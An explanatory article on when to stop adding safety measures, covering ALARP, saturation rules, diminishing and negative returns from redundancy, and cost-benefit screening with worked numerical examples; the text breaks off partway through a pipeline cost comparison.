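# When to stop adding safety measures: saturation, cost-benefit analysis and the ALARP principle

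## What would it mean to have done enough for safety?

A safety measure is anything people add to a system or activity to make harm less likely or less severe, such as a relief valve, a guard rail or a second signature on a work permit. Returns usually diminish, because the early measures tend to be cheap and remove most of the danger, while later ones cost more and remove less. There is no natural point at which to stop, because an engineer can nearly always think of another alarm or inspection, and no number of them brings the danger to zero. Black and Niehaus illustrate this with road safety in *How Safe is 'Too' Safe?*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Crash fences along every street and an underpass at every level crossing would make the roads safer, but no country can build them all.

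Somebody therefore has to decide when to stop adding safety measures. A stopping rule is a condition for doing so, set in advance. British safety law builds on one such rule, the principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Roughly, the duty-holder (the person or organisation legally responsible for a risk) must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Other rules depend only on how much risk remains, or only on how much the next measure would remove. These rules can give different answers for the same site at the same time.

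### Hazard and risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a short HSE guide for its own staff, distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause its harm, together with a measure of that harm. The risk from wet stairs therefore depends on both how likely someone is to fall and how badly the fall would injure them.

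The distinction has practical uses. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains at length how the regulator reaches its decisions, uses the example of a flammable substance in storage. HSE prefers to start from the storage, though one could argue that the substance itself is the true hazard and storing it is incidental. Its reason is that starting there leads an assessor to things people can do: not store the substance, store less of it, switch to a safer one, or store it better.

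Engineering standards define risk in much the same way. Electropedia's entry on *risk* (2013), from the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. The usual way is to multiply them to get the expected harm, which is the average loss over a very large number of identical cases.

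This is only one of several meanings of "risk". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the others with smoking. Lung cancer is a risk (the unwanted event), smoking is a risk (its cause), and the risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life is about 50% (a probability). *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists the "statistical expectation value" of unwanted events as one of the common technical meanings. Stopping rules mostly use that quantity because it lets an analyst subtract the risk after a measure from the risk before it and call the difference the measure's effect.

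Multiplying the probability of an accident by the number of deaths loses information. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths, though many people would not regard them as equally bad.

### A site with four possible measures

Take an invented site where one kind of accident would kill 10 people. The probability of the accident is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the site will operate for 40 years. The expected harm is

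10 deaths × 1/1,000 per year × 40 years = 0.4 expected deaths.

The figure of 0.4 deaths is an average over all possible outcomes, including a small chance of a terrible accident. By far the most likely outcome, with a probability of about 96%, is that 40 years pass without the accident. (Strictly, the chance of at least one accident in that time is 3.9% rather than the 4% used in the simple multiplication, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

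To compare the 0.4 expected deaths with the price of a valve, an analyst must convert them to pounds. The conversion uses the value of preventing a fatality, which is the sum assigned to each statistical death averted. At an illustrative value of £2 million, the 0.4 deaths come to £800,000. This total is undiscounted, so a death in the fortieth year counts the same as a death in the first.

The operator can buy four measures and considers them in order. Measure A costs £50,000 and removes 90% of the risk. B costs £30,000 and removes half of the risk left after A. C costs £80,000 and removes half of the risk left after B. D costs £100,000 and removes a fifth of the risk left after C.

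| Measure | Cost | Share of the remaining risk that it removes | Expected deaths removed | Expected deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.4 |
| A | £50,000 | 90% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| B | £30,000 | 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | £80,000 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | £100,000 | 20% | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column gives the residual risk, the expected harm that remains after the measures already in place. The column before it gives the marginal risk reduction, the expected harm that the next measure would remove given those measures. The four measures together cost £260,000 and remove 0.392 expected deaths. Measure A accounts for less than a fifth of the cost and more than nine tenths of the reduction.

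The way a measure reduces expected deaths doesn't affect this calculation. Measure A would leave 0.04 expected deaths whether it cut the yearly probability of the accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 or left the probability unchanged and moved nine of the ten people out of range.

It matters a great deal what was there before. A salesman for measure C could truthfully say that it halves the risk. On the bare site, that would mean 0.2 expected deaths removed. With A and B already in place it means 0.01, a twentieth as much, for the same £80,000. Percentages conceal this, which is why the table gives expected deaths as well. (The comparison assumes that C removes the same share of the risk whatever else the operator has installed. Real measures are often less obliging.)

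### Three ways to stop

The simplest rule is to stop at a fixed target. The operator picks a level of risk beforehand and adds measures until the residual risk falls below it. This requires only the target and an estimate of the residual risk, so the operator can ignore what the next measure would cost and how much risk it would remove.

One common way to set a safety target is to compare it with risks that people already accept. Black and Niehaus cite a suggestion that a new technology should carry a risk at least ten times lower than well-established ones. They also recognized that such comparisons do not settle whether a given technology should be made safer still. An operator who has met the target may skip an improvement that costs almost nothing, while one who cannot meet it must keep spending at almost any price. Regulators also do not have numerical criteria for every risk. HSE proposed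 them only for very limited categories, such as risks involving deaths.

A second rule is to stop at saturation, when further measures would remove little or no risk. To apply this rule, the operator needs to estimate how much risk the next measure would remove and decide what counts as "little", but can ignore the measure's price and the total remaining risk.

That second omission is easy to miss. If none of the four measures worked at the site, the marginal reduction would be nil from the start, and under a pure saturation rule the operator would stop with all 0.4 expected deaths remaining. A site can therefore be saturated and still dangerous, because saturation describes only the measures on offer. "Little" also needs a careful definition, because a threshold set as a share of the remaining risk can lead to a different decision from one set in expected deaths. Measure D removes a fifth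 of the risk that remains when it is added, but that is only 0.002 expected deaths, or 0.5% of the site's original risk.

The remaining rule is to stop when the next measure costs too much for the risk it removes. To apply it, the operator needs to know how much the measure would reduce risk, what it would cost, and how much money a given reduction in risk is worth. In its simplest version, the rule doesn't depend on how much total risk remains.

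ALARP belongs to this last family. In HSE's wording, the assessor compares the risk to be avoided with the sacrifice "in money, time and trouble" that avoiding it would take. The comparison is weighted in favour of safety, and HSE allows that weight to grow with the size of the initial risk, so the decision also depends on how high the risk was to begin with. HSE's framework also contains something like a fixed limit, since it treats some risks as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Real regimes mix the rules, but it is still useful to distinguish them because each depends on a different estimate, and an operator may have good evidence for one estimate and hardly any for another.

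### Where the word "saturation" comes from

"Saturation" is not a standard term in ALARP guidance, and it does not appear in *ALARP "at a glance"*. There, HSE warns its staff against demanding ever more protective barriers, the "belt and braces" approach, and gives cost as the reason. A barrier may therefore be more than the law can require even if it would still do some good.

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* comes closest to this idea when it observes that, as controls accumulate, residual risks may fall so low that additional measures are likely to be grossly disproportionate to the reduction they achieve. This is a prediction about the outcome of a cost comparison, which someone still has to make. HSE also wants the existing controls monitored in case the risks change. The document is old, but its framework still stands. In June 2025, HSE said it was reviewing its 2001 guidelines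 for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

Saturation is an established stopping rule in two other fields. One is qualitative research, where social scientists work from interviews and observation and must decide when they have done enough interviews. Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, trace the usage to the sociologists Glaser and Strauss and their method of grounded theory, in which the researcher builds a theory from the data as they come in. Glaser and Strauss considered a category saturated when additional data no longer helped the researcher to develop it. They also required the researcher to first seek out groups as different from one another as possible, a condition that later users often drop.

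The term has since loosened, and Saunders and colleagues distinguish four models of it, from the full development of a theory to the interviewer's sense of hearing the same comments again. A conference abstract by Lauher-Charest, Jackson and Saucier (2026), *A comprehensive literature review of definitions and methods for assessing saturation*, defines it broadly as the point where additional data produce no new relevant themes. Whichever version a researcher adopts, Saunders and colleagues call the judgement "a predictive statement about the unobserved based on the observed", because the researcher has not done the interviews he declares unnecessary. Rahimi and Khatooni (2024), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, record the term "pseudo-saturation" for mistakenly believing that nothing new remains. They list stopping early and failing to explore other perspectives among its causes.

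The other field is software testing, where testers often run a program on very large numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. This is called fuzzing when the aim is to find security flaws. Testers commonly track coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have executed. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a "saturation effect" in random testing, where coverage grows more and more slowly as tests accumulate, until further change is negligible.

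Lipp, Elsner and colleagues (2023), in *Green Fuzzing*, turned this into a formal rule with three parts. S is a proxy measure, something countable that stands in for the testers' success in finding bugs. δ is the saturation window, the length of time for which S must stand nearly still. ε is the amount by which S may grow during that window and still count as standing still. The testers stop when

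S(now) − S(a time δ ago) ≤ ε.

The answer then depends on the choice of S. In one of their examples, a fuzzer called FairFuzz tested a small program for almost 18 hours without causing a crash, and only afterwards reached the vulnerable code. Testers who watched the crash count would have seen a flat line and stopped before the first bug, while testers who watched coverage would have seen that the fuzzer was still reaching new parts of the program.

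Saturation in testing means that further tests would reveal nothing new, but for the operator of a hazardous site it would have to mean that a further measure would prevent no more harm. Coverage is at best indirect evidence of that. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, divides the testers' problem into three questions: how likely the next test is to expose a vulnerability when none has appeared so far, how much of that likelihood a certifying body should allow, and how far it would fall if testing continued. He calls this likelihood "residual risk", so the term means a probability of discovery, not an amount of expected harm. Böhme had met representatives of a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much residual risk was allowable, and the individual researcher decided when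 to stop, mostly from experience.

When a method reaches a real plateau, one can either stop or switch to a different method. *FuzzInsight* (2026), on testing neural networks, reports campaigns of at most 15,000 rounds and justifies the limit on the grounds that coverage had saturated by then, so more rounds under the same criteria would probably find fewer and fewer unusual cases. *SysFuSS* (2026), on testing firmware, the software built into devices, switches methods instead. When the average growth in coverage over a recent stretch of rounds drops below a threshold, the system changes to symbolic execution, which works out which inputs would reach code that random ones have missed. The plateau in that case is the limit of one method. Similarly, an operator who has fitted many alarms at a site may find that another would remove almost no risk, while moving the canteen away from the storage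 tanks would still remove a good deal.

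## Why does each further measure tend to remove less risk, and when does it add risk?

Each further measure tends to remove less risk partly because an operator with a free choice starts with whatever removes the most risk for the money and leaves the weaker measures for later. Black and Niehaus build their curve of diminishing returns by ranking the available measures by the risk each removes per dollar, then adding them up from best to worst. Any list of unequal measures sorted this way gives a flattening curve. In the examples they collect, car seat belts cost about $0.3 million for each life saved, in the dollars of the time. Six extra charcoal beds at a nuclear power plant, which trap radioactive gases, cost $22 million per life, and a proposal for twelve came to $150 million per life.

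Operators don't always add measures in that order. If the operator of the example site had started with measure D, it would have removed a fifth of the original 0.4 expected deaths, or 0.08. Measure A would then have removed 0.288, more than the measure before it. A series of measures that each remove little risk may only mean that the operator chose the less effective ones first.

### Layers that multiply

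Each further measure also removes less risk when all the measures are equally effective, because each one can reduce only the risk that the others have left. Suppose that every layer of protection at the site halves the remaining risk, starting from 0.4 expected deaths. The first layer then removes 0.2 expected deaths, the fifth removes 0.0125 and the tenth about 0.0004.

The tenth layer halves the remaining risk, just as the first did. Risk therefore falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, although it appears to level off on an ordinary graph. An operator who stops when the next layer would remove less than 0.001 expected deaths will stop after the eighth, but one whose threshold is 10% of the remaining risk will never stop, because every layer removes half. Across a thousand similar sites, the tenth layer would prevent about 0.4 deaths, the number expected at one unprotected site.

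The political scientist Jonathan Bendor gives a stronger version of this using car brakes, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If a braking circuit fails with probability 1/10, two independent circuits both fail with probability 1/100, and three all fail with probability 1/1,000. These figures are correct only if the circuits fail independently.

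### Shared causes set a floor

In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four of its engines stopped. Four engines protect well against a worn bearing in one of them, but all four take in the same air. The ash caused a common-cause failure, in which a single event or flaw defeats several safety measures at once. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

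Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, write that redundant components rarely fail independently, for instance because the same external load acts on all of them. They add that a redundant component still generally makes the system less likely to fail.

Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose a site has n identical devices, each of which fails with probability p when needed. A fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables all the devices together, so p is the sum of βp for the shared cause and (1 − β)p for a device's own faults.

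All n devices fail together if the shared cause strikes, or if every device happens to fail for its own reasons. The devices' own faults are independent, so the probability of n of them at once is ((1 − β)p)ⁿ. Adding the two gives

P(all n fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp.

The sum is approximate because it counts the very rare overlap twice. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, a device fails from its own faults with probability 0.0095 and from the shared cause with probability 0.0005.

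| Number of devices | Probability that all fail, if every failure is independent | Probability that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |

The second device makes total failure about 17 times less likely. The third reduces the remaining probability by 15%, and the fourth by less than 0.2%. More devices cannot bring the probability below βp, which is 0.0005. An analyst who assumed that failures were independent would underestimate the probability of all three devices failing by a factor of 500.

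The operator can get below this plateau by separating the devices or by adding a different kind. If separate rooms and power supplies halve β, two devices fail together with a probability of about 0.00035, which is lower than any number of devices could achieve in the original arrangement. Adding a crude device that fails one time in ten, but never from the shared cause, would lower the floor from 0.0005 to 0.00005. That would reduce the risk far more than a fourth copy of the original device.

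The model is a simplification, because a real shared cause may disable only two devices out of four. In addition, β must be estimated from very rare events. Downer (2009) argues in *When failure is an option* that ambiguities in how regulators reason about redundancy lead to imperfect predictions of its effects in practice.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Separate copies of software can fail together even when nothing physical connects them. Programs don't wear out, so a wrong answer usually comes from a mistake in writing the program, and two people can make the same mistake independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on the same input, and the majority answer is used. The method relies on different teams rarely making the same mistake.

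*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that testing wouldn't filter out the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong.

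Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number was about ten times that and 100 standard deviations above the expected number, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

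Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does on a machine with limited precision. More than one programmer, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways they can. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. One explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody.

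The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics said that the student programmers had worked too casually, that there were too few acceptance tests and that the program was too small. They claimed that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that a later UCLA study had produced different results.

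Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code and had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. The outcome of a vote depends on which programs fail together, and different faults can make two programs do so. They also objected that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ. Finally, they cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, which one of the critics had helped to carry out and whose analysis also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

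The critics were right that the result might not extend to other programs, but Knight and Leveson had already said so in the original paper. The claim that better practice would restore independence needed an experiment to support it, and according to Knight and Leveson, nobody had run one.

Redundancy can still help a good deal, even when failures are not independent. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, a single version failed on an average of 0.0007 of the inputs, while a vote among three versions failed on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0000015 of the inputs (3 × 0.0007²).

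In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

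The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group of three failed on 419. Ron and colleagues counted the same number of joint failures within each of the three languages. Many of the programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Voting removed the mistakes peculiar to one program and left the shared one, much as in the beta-factor model. The study covers one specification, the same one as in 1986, so it is weak evidence of how large the shared part of the failures would be elsewhere.

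### Measures that need each other

A further measure can also remove more risk than the one before it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that a security system at a nuclear site has to detect attackers, delay them and defeat them. If nobody detects the attackers, even the best guards won't help.

Suppose that the sensors at a site notice 10% of intrusions, and the guards stop 10% of the intrusions the sensors notice. The site then stops 1% of all intrusions. Improving the sensors to notice 90% would raise this to 9%, and so would improving the guards to stop 90% instead. With both improvements, the site would stop 81%. Whichever improvement comes first adds 8 percentage points, and the second adds 72.

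A backup brake has to work only when the other brake fails, so the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities. Detection and response, however, must both work every time, so the probability of success is the product of their success probabilities, and improving one does little while the other is still unreliable.

An operator who tries improvements one at a time, and drops each one that does little, might reject the sensors and then the guards. The operator would then stop at saturation because no single change reduces risk much, even though adding both together would.

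Even identical measures can have rising returns at first. Bunn cites interviews in which guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A few more guards might persuade all of them to stay and fight.

### Measures that do harm of their own

Every safety measure adds some risk, because somebody has to install and maintain it, and it may fail in a dangerous way. Early measures remove much more risk than they add. But as measures accumulate, there is less risk left to remove, while the risk added by the next measure may stay the same.

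As the fourth measure at the example site, measure D removes 0.002 expected deaths. Suppose that installing it means working at height, with a 1 in 400 chance that a fitter falls and dies. That adds 0.0025 expected deaths, so D would do more harm than good. If the operator had installed D first, it would have removed 0.08 expected deaths, far more than the installation added. Black and Niehaus mention a similar real case, in which medical authorities stopped recommending smallpox vaccination when the risk from the vaccine became higher than the risk of catching the disease.

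A safety device can also cause an accident. Farnam Street describes a near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off, blocked a pipe and stopped the coolant from reaching the core.

The best-known argument that safety measures can backfire is by the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States was hurrying to put more guards at its nuclear facilities, and Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that this could make them less secure.

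Sagan explains one part of the argument with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street reprints. An extra engine may keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it may also explode or catch fire and destroy everything. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. To see what follows, suppose that one working engine is enough to fly on, and that each engine fails with probability 0.01 (an invented figure, and far too high for a real engine). A destructive failure then has probability 0.004 per engine and a harmless one 0.006. The aircraft crashes if at least one engine fails destructively or if all of them fail harmlessly:

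P(crash) = 1 − (1 − 0.004)ⁿ + 0.006ⁿ.

This gives 0.0100 for one engine, 0.0080 for two, 0.0120 for three and 0.0159 for four. Two engines are safest, and four are worse than one. In the beta-factor model, the shared cause was there from the start, so extra devices neither reduced nor increased the risk. Here each engine adds its own chance of destroying the others, so the risk falls to a minimum and then rises. With these numbers, a third engine would help only if fewer than about 1% of failures were destructive. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

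### Guards who rely on each other

Guards, unlike engines, know about one another. A guard who expects a colleague to notice an intruder may pay less attention, which Sagan calls social shirking. Norman cites the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He suspects fewer reviewers would have done better, but one case isn't enough to tell, since nobody knows what a smaller group would have missed.

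Sagan's model of shirking starts with a single guard who is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied with different assumptions. In two of his versions, each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. In another, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each new colleague makes everyone 1.2 times as effective until the force reaches ten. The table shows the results for small forces, assuming the force succeeds if at least one guard does.

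| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: times 0.85 | Bunn: times 0.95 | Bunn: times 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

Adding a sixth guard makes the whole force worthless under Sagan's assumption, but is still a clear gain under Bunn's most optimistic one. Bunn considers the multiplying versions more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that effectiveness collapses after the first few. But he had no measurements either, and wrote that no public data existed on how strong these effects are. He proposed collecting some through exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real sites.

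Bunn also found other reasons for Sagan's worry. If a site puts more guards on duty by lengthening their shifts, they will be tired, and hasty hiring may weaken background checks. Interviews suggested that this was happening at some American plants. Bad hires matter because a guard may be working with the thieves. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities, but this figure doesn't show whether sites with more guards suffer more theft. Bunn notes that a site with a larger force can require two people to be present at critical points at all times, and that one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five.

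Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's mechanisms. In the simulation, infiltration by insiders made extra guards backfire, and shirking made that worse. These results depend heavily on the assumptions that the chance of infiltration grows with the number of guards and that the capacity to supervise them stays fixed. At a 2017 panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats*, Sagan said that his exchange with Bunn had been rather theoretical and had made both of them realize that good empirical work on insider threats was lacking.

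### Taking back the safety

People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk. This is called risk compensation, or "overcompensation" in Sagan's article. Sagan cites research which found that laws requiring child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. This is the best-supported of his examples, though it doesn't show how reactor operators behave.

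Sagan's longest example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed the critical joint in the booster rocket, the second as a backup. The night before the launch, engineers worried that cold would stop the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at the manufacturer initially favoured a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold then disabled both rings, a common-cause failure, and in Sagan's view the backup had also encouraged the managers to launch. Others blame schedule pressure or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, an engineering culture that had come to accept warning signs as normal, and one accident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

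If a measure removes 90% of the risk of each trip, people would have to compensate by making ten times as many trips to cancel its benefit, but if it removes 20%, they would need to make only 25% more. Later measures usually remove a smaller share of the risk, so less compensation is enough to cancel them.

Norman observes that dedicated workers get around safety and security rules that stop them from getting their work done. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember. He draws on everyday experience and gives no figures for how often this happens. Rae and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for safety work that accumulates and persists without making operations safer. Clutter needn't be dangerous in itself, but it takes time that people could have spent on something useful.

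A very good safety record can also cause problems. In 2001 the safety researcher René Amalberti wrote about the paradoxes of almost totally safe transport systems. Elvik, a Norwegian transport researcher, took up the subject using Norway's railways as an example. Years without a single passenger death in rail, air or sea travel are not uncommon in Norway. Elvik asks whether such a system reaches a limit because too little information is left to learn from, and whether managers lose interest in safety. If they do, existing measures may deteriorate while the accident figures still look excellent.

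### Moving the risk to someone else

Some measures protect one group of people but harm another. Black and Niehaus tried to estimate how many people die making safety equipment. They assumed that such equipment consists of 60% machinery and electrical goods, 30% construction work and 10% services. Using economic tables for West Germany, they traced these back through mining, steelmaking and transport, and added up the deaths, injuries and illnesses, counting 6,000 lost working days as one death. They estimated that making a million dollars' worth of equipment causes about 0.02 deaths among workers. A much rougher estimate of the harm to the public added about 0.01, for a total of about one death per $33 million of equipment.

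Measures that cost more than $33 million per life saved would therefore kill more people than they save. Installing six charcoal beds at each of ten reactors would cost about $30 million and save about 1.4 lives, but making the beds would cause about 0.9 deaths. By the same method, the proposal with twelve beds would cause 4.5 deaths for each life saved.

One objection is that the same workers would otherwise be making something else, and some of them would die doing that. Black and Niehaus reply that other goods would at least bring society some benefit. This only partly answers the objection, because if the builders would otherwise put up an office block, cancelling the charcoal beds saves few of their lives. The calculation also rests on German accident data from 1973, so the $33 million figure is too old to use today. It still shows that making a safety measure can do more harm than the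 measure prevents, even when the measure works perfectly.

A safety measure can also add risk if its cost drives customers to a more dangerous alternative. The Conversation's *Planes, trains and automobiles* argues that railways could be made much safer, but only at a cost that would price passengers off the trains and onto less safe transport. Road travel typically accounts for more than 90% of transport deaths, according to Elvik. The railway's accident record could still improve, because the extra deaths would happen on the roads.

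## Where does cost-benefit analysis say to stop?

Cost-benefit analysis adds the cost of safety measures to the cost of the harm they fail to prevent. The right amount of safety is the amount that minimizes this total.

Let x be the total spent on safety, R(x) the expected harm that remains after spending it, and V the price of one unit of harm. The whole bill is

x + V·R(x).

Another pound of spending adds a pound to the first term and takes something off the second. If it takes off more than a pound, the bill falls. The bill is smallest where the two changes cancel, which is where

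−V·R′(x) = 1.

R′(x) is the slope of the harm curve, and it is negative because harm falls as spending rises. In words, the operator should stop when the next pound would remove less than a pound's worth of harm.

### A curve that gives an exact answer

Suppose each pound removes the same share of whatever risk is left, like the equal layers of protection that each halve it. The harm then follows the curve R(x) = R₀·e^(−kx), where R₀ is the harm with no spending and k measures how effective the spending is. Every 1/k pounds cuts the remaining harm by about 63%. Putting this curve into the condition above gives

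k·V·R₀·e^(−kx) = 1, and so x* = ln(k·V·R₀)/k.

At that point V·R(x*) = 1/k, so harm worth exactly 1/k remains.

At the example site, the initial harm V·R₀ is £800,000. If 1/k is £50,000, the best amount to spend is £50,000 × ln(16), or about £139,000. That leaves £50,000 of expected harm (0.025 deaths at £2 million each), so spending and remaining harm total about £189,000. After £100,000 of spending, the next pound would still remove £2.17 of harm, but after £200,000 it would remove only 29p.

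The remaining harm, 1/k, doesn't depend on the site's initial risk. A site with ten times the initial risk should spend about £115,000 more and end up with the same £50,000 of harm. The remaining harm doesn't depend on V either, but doubling V to £4 million adds about £35,000 to the best amount to spend and halves the expected deaths that remain. If the initial harm is worth less than 1/k, even the first pound spent prevents less than a pound of harm, so the best amount to spend is zero.

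### Applying the rule to the four measures

An operator can't add real safety measures in arbitrarily small amounts, so it compares the cost of each one with the value of the harm it would remove. Measure A costs £50,000 and removes 0.36 expected deaths, worth £720,000. Measure B costs £30,000 and removes £40,000 of harm. Both pass because the harm they remove is worth more than they cost. Measure C costs £80,000 and removes only £20,000 of harm, so it fails.

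Rejecting C doesn't automatically dispose of D. Without C in place, D has more risk to work on and removes 0.004 expected deaths instead of 0.002. That is still worth only £8,000, against a cost of £100,000, so D fails too. The totals show the same thing:

| Measures adopted | Spending | Value of remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| A | £50,000 | £80,000 | £130,000 |
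| A and B | £80,000 | £40,000 | £120,000 |
| A, B and C | £160,000 | £20,000 | £180,000 |
| All four | £260,000 | £16,000 | £276,000 |

The costs should be net of any savings. HSE tells its inspectors to subtract benefits unrelated to health and safety from the duty-holder's costs. If C also saved the operator £65,000 in lost production, its net cost would be £15,000 and it would pass.

### Nothing can be worth more than the risk that is left

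After A and B, the remaining harm at the site is worth £40,000. A perfect measure would remove all of it and nothing more, so no further measure costing over £40,000 can pay, whatever it is and however well it works. The operator can reject it without estimating its effect. (The limit applies to the net cost, since a measure may bring other savings.)

American nuclear regulation uses this shortcut. Since a 1989 court decision about the Limerick power station, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to consider extra measures against severe accidents when it licenses a reactor. There can be many candidates, and estimating how much each would reduce the risk of a meltdown is laborious. NRC's *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance* therefore starts by assuming that a measure would eliminate the risk of a severe accident. The analyst adds up four benefits: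 avoided radiation doses to the public, avoided doses to workers, avoided property damage outside the plant, and avoided on-site costs, such as cleanup and replacement power. The analyst drops the measure if it costs more than this total, called the "maximum benefit".

For each remaining measure, the analyst now counts only the accidents it could affect, which reduces the limit for that measure. NRC's *SAMA Cost/Benefit Screening Analysis* (2001) does this for groups of measures. One group contained four proposals for better battery power, including extra batteries and fuel cells. The analysts assumed batteries that worked perfectly for 24 hours, found that even these would not be worth the cost, and screened out all four proposals.

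The size of the limit determines how many improvements it rules out. In the *Beaver Valley Power Station Units 1 & 2 License Renewal Application*, the benefit of eliminating all core-damage risk came to $5,120,856 over 20 years. According to NRC, hardware changes cost from several hundred thousand to a few million dollars, so a limit of $5 million would leave most of them under consideration until the second stage. New reactor designs may start with a much lower risk, and NRC expects that the standard list of improvements would probably not be cost-effective for them.

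The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis Guidance Document* (2005), written for the industry, reports that the measures whose benefits exceed their costs are mostly changes to procedures and minimal changes to hardware. Even when a measure passes this test, an operator renewing a plant's licence need not carry it out as part of the renewal unless it concerns the ageing of the plant.

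The shortcut depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining risk. If the analysts have overlooked a way for the plant to fail, the limit is too low and will rule out measures against that failure as well as other measures.

### Three ways to get the sum wrong

A common mistake is to compare only the total cost of a safety programme with its total benefit. All four measures at the example site cost £260,000 and remove £784,000 of harm, a return of three to one. The average is high because A is so effective, but the last £180,000 removes only £24,000 of harm.

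The same thing can happen when an analyst compares two options with the starting point but not with each other. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), includes a worked example with fictional figures. A rural pipeline carries a risk of 0.000431 expected casualties a year, and the operator can protect it with slabs or replace a stretch with thicker pipe.

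| Option | Cost per year | Expected casualties per year afterwards | Cost per casualty averted, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | £9,375 | 0.0000612 | £25 million |
| Thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.0000296 | £62 million |

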